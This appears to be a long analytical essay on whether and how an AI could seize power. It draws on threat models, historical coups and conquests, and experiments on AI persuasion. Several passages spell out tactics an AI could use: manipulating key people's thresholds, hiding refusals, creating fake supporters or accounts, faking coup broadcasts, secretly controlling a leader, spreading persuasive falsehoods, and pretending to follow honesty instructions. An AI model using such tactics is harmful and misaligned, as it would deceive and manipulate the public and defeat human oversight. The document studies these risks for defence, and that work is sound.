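Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found something similar in an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an AI model. About half of these people relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. The others used the model for little more than information and advice, or not at all, and their essays were about as varied as those of the people without access.

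The heavy users chose to rely on AI, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. They also felt the essays were less in their own voice, which suggests they had not simply adopted the view expressed in the essays. But readers see only the essay, so if officials let AI write their memos this way, their colleagues might wrongly conclude that nobody had a strong objection.

Asking an AI only to edit may not avoid the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues gave 86 students' essays about self-driving cars to models from three companies. The models shifted the essays' meaning in the same direction, towards support for the cars, and sometimes changed a conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar.

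The evidence on political opinions does not show that talking with language models makes people's views converge. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier events at which people had discussed the same issues with one another. The human discussions reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations increased it by 0.03 points, a change that could easily be chance.

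Flattery by chatbots may help keep people's opinions apart. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that people who use AI to write political posts tend to affirm the view of the group they are posting in, which would push groups further apart.

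Human diversity is only partly reassuring, because an AI would not need people to agree about taxes or religion. It could endorse each group's existing opinions, earn every group's trust, and give them all the same false advice on the one decision it needed to influence. People would still appear as divided as ever. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites an experiment in which writing with a model that favoured one side of a debate shifted both people's arguments and the opinions they later reported. Most studies of this kind cover a single session or a limited sample, so they can't show what years of advice would do.

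### How one person can stop a crowd

The model so far leaves out people's influence on one another. Someone who privately opposes an AI may still wait to see whether colleagues refuse its orders first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks.

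His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

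Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower. If a share s has joined so far, F(s) will have joined at the next step, and the process stops when F(s) equals s. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the first riot on a crowd of radicals and describing the second crowd as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds.

Diversity can help a movement start. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) notes that people who are all keen to act may wait indefinitely for someone else to go first. A group whose thresholds (the number of others who must act before a person joins) are spread evenly from 0 to 99 is much less keen on average, but everyone in it ends up joining.

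Suppose 100 officials have these evenly spread thresholds for disobeying a leader whom an AI controls. If nobody interferes, all of them will disobey. But an AI that knew their thresholds could persuade the one official with threshold 1 to stay loyal. The official with threshold 0 would then disobey alone, and the other 98 would acquiesce without the AI persuading any of them. The AI could get the same result by hiding the first refusal from everyone else.

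Thresholds could also help an AI's supporters. Suppose the officials are instead deciding whether to endorse giving an AI permanent authority, and only one has done so because nobody wants to be second. If the AI invented one convincing supporter, the officials with threshold 2 would see two endorsements and add their own, and eventually all 100 would endorse it. Burtell and Woodside warn that AI could cheaply create many impersonators to make an idea look more popular than it is. Because people tend to conform to what they think others believe, the idea can then become popular.

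An AI would find this harder in practice. It would need to know people's thresholds quite accurately, which might change with each day's news. A large organisation would probably have several people at each low threshold, so winning over one of them might make no difference. Granovetter's model also takes people's preferences as given, but a persuasive AI could try to raise or lower their thresholds, and so could its opponents.

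### Committed minorities

A small group may be able to change what everyone else does if its members never give way. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The pair earned money if both people typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

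The researchers then added people instructed to push a different name. In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, it failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using its name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, 72% to 100% of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

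Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which each player remembers about a dozen recent interactions and chooses the name most likely to match the next partner's. Once enough recent partners have used the new name, a player does better to switch, and each switch gives others more reason to do the same. In large populations, the model's tipping point is 24.3%. But they warn that 25% is not a universal figure, since the tipping point depends on features such as how much people remember. The 3.5% rule for protest movements is unrelated and comes from historical campaigns.

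The experiment provides little evidence about changing beliefs, because players had no reason to care which name won. In notes that share the study's title, *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, a critic objects that players earned ten cents for every match, so they may have switched only for the money. In real life, people often have to pay or take risks to join a minority. Centola and colleagues found that a bias towards the old convention raised the tipping point only slightly, but that result comes from their model, not from human players.

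Later work suggests that the tipping point varies with circumstances. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni and colleagues, 2021) tested a threshold model in a large laboratory experiment. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues could predict the tipping point from measurable features of the population. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 study in which committed minorities changed the conventions of groups of AI agents, but describes simulations with such agents as still unreliable. If the result holds outside simulations, a few compromised systems might change how a larger group of AI advisers behaves.

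The results offer some hope to people who want to resist an AI, because they might not have to convince a majority. Suppose a quarter of a hospital's doctors refuse to act on any AI decision that a human has not signed. Their colleagues have to work with them, so signing might become the normal practice even if most doctors think it is a waste of time.

An AI's supporters could do the same in reverse by refusing to work with anyone who checks its decisions. They might also have an advantage online, where the AI could create the minority itself using fake accounts. On a forum with 300 regular members, 100 fake accounts would make up a quarter of the total. Centola and colleagues mention that the Chinese government has done something similar, using anonymous commenters to shift online discussions away from grievances and towards national pride. Fake accounts would be much less useful in a hospital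 or an army unit, where people know their colleagues in person.

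## What history shows about small groups taking power

Small groups have often taken control of countries where most people did not support them. To compare such a group with an AI seeking control, it helps to know how many people the group persuaded, how many it forced, and how many went along. The number who went along is usually a guess, because historians can count votes and soldiers much better than they can count people who stayed at home.

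### The Bolsheviks, 1917–18

By the autumn of 1917, Russia's Provisional Government was losing a war and could no longer rely on its own troops. The Bolsheviks, a revolutionary party led by Vladimir Lenin, promised peace and land. They had won majorities in the elected councils of workers and soldiers in Moscow and in Petrograd, then the capital. In early November, armed workers, soldiers and sailors occupied Petrograd's bridges, railway stations and telephone exchange, and arrested the ministers. Most of the city's garrison of well over 100,000 soldiers took no part in the rising, but very few of them defended the government.

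Later that month, Russians elected a Constituent Assembly to write a constitution. The Bolsheviks got about a quarter of the votes, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, whom most peasants supported, got about 40%. But the Bolsheviks did much better where it mattered most for holding power, winning almost half the vote in Petrograd and Moscow and most of the soldiers' votes on the fronts nearest to those cities.

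Russia's Constituent Assembly met only once, in January 1918. On the day it opened, troops loyal to the Bolsheviks fired on a march supporting it, and by the next day guards had locked the deputies out. Three-quarters of voters had chosen parties other than the Bolsheviks, but no large revolt followed immediately. Many peasants cared less about an assembly in a distant city than about the land they were taking from landowners, which Lenin's government let them keep.

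The Bolsheviks used force on a much larger scale afterwards, in a civil war that killed millions of people. They conscripted millions of men and took on tens of thousands of former tsarist officers, whose skills they needed. To keep these officers loyal, they threatened the families of any who changed sides. So they took power with the support of a minority and the acquiescence of most other people, and then coerced some of the key people they needed to keep it. Even their own voters had not consented to one-party rule, because the Bolsheviks had campaigned for the Assembly to meet.

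### Hitler, 1932–33

Support for Adolf Hitler's Nazi party fell from 37% of the vote in July 1932 to 33% in November. It was the largest party in parliament but had no majority. President Paul von Hindenburg had the power to appoint the chancellor, and he had already refused Hitler the job. In January 1933 a former chancellor, Franz von Papen, and a few others, including Hindenburg's son, persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. Papen expected to use Hitler's popularity and to control him through a cabinet in which the Nazis held only three posts.

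President Hindenburg made the decision to appoint Hitler chancellor, on the advice of a handful of others. They would hardly have considered Hitler if nearly 12 million people had not just voted for his party, so he needed mass support, though never a majority, as well as the agreement of a few key people. Papen, one of the advisers, expected to be able to control Hitler. A leader who puts AI systems in charge of an army because they seem loyal makes the same mistake.

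After a fire in the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. The Nazis still won only 44% of the vote in the March election. Hitler then asked parliament to pass the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without it. The Act needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed by 444 to 94. All 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent. The Catholic Centre Party supplied 72 of the votes in favour. Hitler had promised to respect the rights of the Church, and his stormtroopers stood in and around the hall.

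The Enabling Act of 1933 needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It would still have passed with 69% if the 107 missing deputies had come and voted against it, or if they had stayed away but the Centre Party had voted against it. It would have failed, with 58%, only if both groups had voted against it. Hitler had therefore used more force and more persuasion than the vote required, which protected him if either one fell short.

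The Centre deputies are hard to classify because some believed Hitler's promises, some feared what would happen to them or their party if they refused, and some probably voted for both reasons.

### A few hundred Spaniards

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no supporters there, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo used Cortés's conquest, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's campaigns around the Indian Ocean as precedents for AI takeover.

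Horses, steel and a few cannons helped Cortés in battle, but he also found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When the city rebelled, the Spaniards killed the emperor and fled, with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% or less of the army that took the city. Their allies had agreed to fight the Aztecs but not to live under Spanish rule, which the Spaniards later imposed in breach of their treaties.

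Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. The emperor, Atahualpa, let him approach because Pizarro claimed to come in peace. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa felt safe because he had an army of about 40,000 nearby. The Spaniards ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him prisoner. His army backed away, perhaps fearing for his life. For months Pizarro gave orders through him. After killing him, the Spaniards allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors, but they took 40 years to put down all resistance.

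Pizarro coerced one man, Atahualpa, and thousands of others held back because they were used to obeying him. An AI could likewise gain control of a whole chain of command by controlling the person at the top. When people know the leader is a captive, this works only while they keep obeying him, and in Tenochtitlan the Aztecs stopped obeying Moctezuma while the Spaniards still held him. An AI that secretly controlled a leader might keep control for longer.

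### Are the conquistadors a good precedent?

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had learned from earlier conquests and their opponents had never faced anything similar. They knew, for example, when they could get away with breaking a promise.

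Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer a much larger society, even if it knows very little about that society at first. The force doesn't have to be united. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and halfway through he had to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He then added the survivors to his army.

An AI might therefore not need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, rather than between humans and robots. By the end, the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who rebel.

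The main objection is that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease. *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* by Macmillan credits smallpox as much as Spanish resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlan. In Peru, smallpox had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, that it also struck Cortés's native allies, and that Cortés still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. Even if an epidemic had killed nine in ten of their opponents, the Spaniards would still have been badly outnumbered. But an epidemic that kills commanders and farmers weakens a society more than the death toll suggests.

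Afonso had no such help from disease or civil war, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and by 1513 he had largely carried out Portugal's plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. But holding ports is much easier than ruling the empires behind them, so his case is weaker evidence about a takeover. The American cases mainly support the narrower conclusion that a small force can conquer a large society already in serious trouble.

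Kokotajlo also argues that he didn't just pick the successes, because the conquistadors had few failures. But some of their expeditions did fail, including one led by Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast. Narváez later landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, partly because local diseases killed so many of them.

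The comparison with AI is also weaker if experience gave the conquistadors their edge. No AI has ever taken over the world, so an AI would lack that experience, and its opponents could have read about Cortés. Kokotajlo suggests greater intelligence might make up for this. He says he is not a historian and presents the cases as suggestive rather than as proof.

### Coups

Most people who overthrow a government by coup already work for it. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the country's leader. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that measure, the group that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 failed, because it held power for only three days.

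Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a later version of their data, which lists 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024.

A person planning a coup should expect a less than even chance of success. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them as an excuse for repression, so their data also omit real conspiracies that the police break up beforehand. If one such plot had collapsed for every attempt that went ahead, about 25% of plots would have succeeded. Plotters also tend to act when they think they can win, so the rate would probably be lower if they had to act at random times.

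Singh (2014), in *Seizing power*, tries to explain why some coups succeed, based partly on a close study of ten coups in Ghana. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers don't want to fight one another, and the losers may go to prison or die. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and picking the wrong side is very dangerous. They therefore try to join whichever side they expect to win.

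Suppose a commander loses 10 points if he backs the losing side and nothing if he backs the winner. He also gains 2 points by staying loyal, because he likes the president. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, loyalty is worth 2 − 10p to him on average, and joining the coup is worth −10(1 − p). Joining is better when p is above 0.6. By the same reasoning, a commander who dislikes the president, and so gains 2 points by joining, will stay loyal if he thinks p is below 0.4. The plotters can therefore win commanders over by convincing them that the coup is likely to succeed, even if they can't convince them that its cause is just.

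This is why a few units can be enough. Suppose an army has 100 battalions and the plotters command three of them. They seize the president's residence, the army headquarters and the main broadcasting station, and announce that the army has taken power. The other 97 commanders don't know how many battalions are involved. If each assumes that the rest will accept the new government, none of them resists, and the plotters win without a fight. A broadcast is especially useful because every commander hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. But if the president goes on the air an hour later with a well-known general beside him, the same commanders may decide that the coup is doomed.

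Singh's evidence includes 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups, and data on 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. Singh found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to make it seem that they were in control and certain to win. This correlation cannot fully separate the effect of appearing to win from the effect of actually winning, since plotters who are winning can more easily convince others that they are.

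An AI might be well suited to this kind of persuasion. It could fake a broadcast, block the president's reply and tell each commander that his neighbours had already joined. It would need to mislead the commanders for only a few hours. They could protect themselves by agreeing in advance how to reach one another without the usual network.

Coup plotters usually have ranks that soldiers recognise, and even a high office may not be enough. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. An AI would probably do better to let a general announce the coup. Most civil servants keep going to work after a coup because they have the same jobs under a new boss. This would also help an AI, though they might not keep working if the new boss were openly a machine.

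### When people refuse to cooperate

Sharp argued that if rulers depend on other people, those people should be able to bring them down by refusing to help. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) tested this with 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

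*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) attributes the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns over violent ones mainly to the number of people who take part. More people can join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied movement has more ways to win over people on whom the ruler depends. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid.

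Other researchers dispute that nonviolence deserves the credit. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that violence and victory both attract attention, so peaceful campaigns that fail are the most likely to be missing from the data. He cites a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

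Dworschak also reran the book's eight main statistical models. In three of them, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant. In the most detailed of the other five, adding a single failed peaceful campaign was usually enough to make it insignificant, because the result had only just passed a lenient significance test. In that model's sample, 29 of 50 nonviolent campaigns succeeded (58%), compared with 23 of 84 violent ones (27%). One more failure would lower the nonviolent rate only to 57%, and researchers would have to have missed about 56 failures for it to fall to 27%.

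The more serious problem is that people may choose peaceful protest where the ruler is already weak, in which case the difference in success rates is weak evidence about the method. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that the data give no clear basis for thinking that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They also found that the book misreported some results, and Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. These criticisms matter less to the question of AI takeover than to activists, because unarmed people have repeatedly brought down governments that had armies. That could hardly have happened if those governments had not needed the people's cooperation.

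### The 3.5% rule

The data also led to the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has survived a challenge in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In a country of 340 million people, that is about 12 million. A movement with so many active members usually has many more sympathisers, so the rule does not mean that the rest of the population is irrelevant.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5% rule a tendency rather than a law. Most successful nonviolent movements never had 3.5% of the population taking part, and Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% did.

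Bahrain may be the most informative case for AI. Its security forces included many recruits from abroad, and in 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent additional forces. Crowds often win soldiers over because the soldiers have friends and relatives in the crowd. Foreign recruits have fewer such ties, and robots would have none.

Resistance has also become less successful in general. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. According to the Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center, movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010.

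Chenoweth blames this mainly on changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, but after 2010 the figure was only 1.3%. Recent campaigns have also relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Governments may also have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. Fake accounts run by AI could make online infiltration much cheaper.

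### Where the precedents run out

None of the people who seized power in these cases had everyone's consent, and many did not have a majority's. Nearly all combined persuasion with force and relied on the inaction of people they had neither convinced nor attacked. So the mere existence of holdouts would probably not stop an AI either, though all of these groups did need some willing helpers.

History is much less useful for estimating how likely an attempt is to succeed. Lenin's life is well documented, while most people who planned a revolution and failed left little trace. The success rate per attempt would matter to an AI that backed several human proxies, but nobody has reliable data on it. Repeated attempts can work, though. Hitler tried to seize power by force in 1923, went to prison, and took office by other means ten years later.

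No human ruler has controlled the whole world. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after twelve years. An AI that took over one country would still have to deal with the others, which might have powerful AI systems of their own. If it took over everywhere, people would have no foreign army to rescue them and nowhere to organise in exile.

All these rulers also depended on human labour, even after they had won. Cortés needed native warriors, Lenin needed the tsar's officers, and Hitler needed millions of people to work in his factories and fight in his army. The past may therefore be a reasonable guide to how many helpers an AI would need to get started, but not to how many it would need once machines could do this work.

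## Experiments on how well AI persuades

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an AI and measure how much their opinions change. In the past two years, they have done this with roughly 100,000 people. Historians cannot run a similar experiment to test whether events in 1933 would have gone differently if Papen had been less persuasive.

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Paid participants recruited online rate how much they agree with a political claim, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant either to an AI that argues for the claim or to a control group, which usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the claim again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Researchers include a control group because people may change their answers a little even when nobody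 tries to persuade them.

An average effect of 10 points can come from many people moving a little or a few moving a lot, so it doesn't show how many changed sides. Suppose 100 people start at 40. If all of them move to 50, the average rises by 10 points but nobody has become a supporter. The average rises by the same amount if 20 of them move to 90 and the rest don't move. The second pattern would be much more useful to an AI that needed a few committed helpers, but neither would win it a majority.

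### AI against champion debaters

The most demanding comparison with humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, the conversations were about British policies and typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

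The AI systems competed against four groups of people. The first were ordinary people from the same website, and the second had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The fourth were 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All but the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

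| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. Among people who initially opposed the claim, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans.

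For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could question it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

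When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally the AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims per conversation also persuaded more.

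AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can say in the time available. The lead would probably be smaller in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at once, but that limit doesn't apply when an AI advises people in writing. Even when slowed down, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion, and a company can run a great many copies of it.

AI is already superhuman at persuasion if that only means beating skilled humans at typed arguments with strangers. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments appeared to be better than AI. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. But few people held more than about 25 conversations each, and the estimation method pulls unusual results towards the average, so it could miss a rare, exceptionally persuasive person. The humans also couldn't rely on a reputation, a friendship or face-to-face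 contact, as great persuaders do. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators, politicians or someone the listener already trusts might do better than the people they tested.

### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues, to learn which features of an AI system make it more persuasive (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025).

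Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect. Later stages of training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of the freely downloadable models by 2.3 points. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People who want a persuasive AI therefore don't necessarily need access to the largest models, so safeguards at the leading companies offer only limited protection.

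Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence also shifted opinions more, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These experiments therefore give little support to the earlier argument that an AI could overcome human diversity by sending everyone a different message. But they also suggest that it may not need to, because a message containing many facts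 persuades many different kinds of people.

Tailoring might work better for an AI that had detailed information about its target. The models in the *Science* study had at most the person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it, and nine demographic and political details. A chatbot that someone had confided in for two years would have far more. Any conversation is also partly tailored, since the AI can answer the person's own objections. This may be one reason Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message.

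They estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of all these features would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. That is a large effect for a chat of about nine minutes, but many people would still disagree at the end. About 30% of claims were wrong under the most persuasive combinations, compared with 16% in the average condition.

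### Why older studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, which would be half a point if people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points.

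The review covered studies available by May 2025, and nine of its twelve estimates came from GPT-4 or older models. Seven compared single messages, most of them under 200 words. If AI's advantage comes from supplying more information than a human can, it should mostly disappear when each side writes one short text, just as it disappeared when Hackenburg and his colleagues slowed the AI down.

Hölbling and colleagues could not confirm this explanation. The type of model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but none was statistically significant alone, and twelve estimates are too few to separate their effects reliably.

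One study in the review did find a clear advantage for AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Each quiz taker had a partner, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly told the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Unusually, the quiz takers earned money for correct answers and the human partners earned money for persuading them.

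Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when their partner was a paid human. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some of them would have got those questions wrong anyway, so Claude misled people less often than the 45.7% suggests. Claude was still better than paid humans at getting people to act against their own financial interests.

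### Voters who had already chosen

People may be easily persuaded about a policy they have rarely thought about, so elections are a harder test. In their 2025 *Nature* study of voters, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

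Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the American conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2–3 points out of 100, more than the average political advert. The effects on policy questions were much larger. In Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. This is probably because most Americans had known for years what they thought of Trump, but few had a settled view on psychedelics.

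The AI was more persuasive when it discussed policies than when it discussed the candidates' personalities. It also persuaded the other side's voters more than existing supporters, whose support could increase less because they already favored the candidate. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing this does not make people immune (Nature Asia, 2025).

These results matter for a takeover because many of the people whose cooperation an AI might need have settled views about their jobs. An engineer who guards a data centre has probably thought harder about whether to let an AI out than most voters have about psychedelics. She may respond more like the Trump voters, whom a short conversation barely moved. But the AI might not have to change her view of AI if it could persuade her of some small technical claim she had no opinion on.

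### Lies work about as well as the truth

An AI that wanted control might have to convince people of things that are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI could do this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to lie. The study had no control group, because earlier research had found that chatting about something else hardly changes such beliefs.

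The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When it argued for the theories, belief rose by 13.6 points, and when it argued against them, belief fell by 12.1. The standard version of GPT-4o had nearly the same results. On average, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but it produced very large changes more often when it argued against a theory. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when arguing against a theory, and 7% when arguing for one.

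The 7% matters most if an AI needs only a few helpers. If an AI had one conversation with each of 1,000 employees and got the same result, about 70 would move 40 points or more towards a belief that was probably false. But everyone in the experiment started out undecided, so a sceptical employee might be much harder to move.

Most of the AI's claims were accurate even when it argued for a conspiracy theory. It often misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. In the conversations with debaters, canvassers and AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a partner's claims were wrong and whether people thought the partner had made things up.

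But people did accept corrections. Immediately after the conversation, a second AI told the people who had been misled that the first AI had misled them, and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversation. This is encouraging if rival AI systems are to expose one another's lies, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a system that had access to exactly what the first one had said, and nobody argued against it.

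The researchers could also make lying less effective in advance, by instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories then fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11. The effect in favour fell partly because the model often refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Three raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16–23 points. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused and argued against the theories instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

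Developers can evidently build a capable model that is reluctant to mislead people. That reluctance protects the public from a person who wants to misuse the model, but it protects them much less from an AI that has its own reasons to lie and can ignore an instruction to be honest or pretend to follow it.

### How far people differ

The average effect of a persuasive AI does not show how many people would resist it. Costello and colleagues used a statistical method to look for characteristics of people who are easier or harder to persuade. They compared belief after the AI argued for a theory with belief after it argued against one. The gap was 17.5 points in the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 points in the quarter who were easiest.

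People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. More educated people were also slightly harder to persuade, but political views, religion, race and age made no reliable difference. An AI looking for people who are easy to persuade would therefore learn little from a voter register and more from a record of how people talk to chatbots, which it might already have.

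Knowledge of an issue may offer a little protection against persuasion by AI. In the debating experiments, AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

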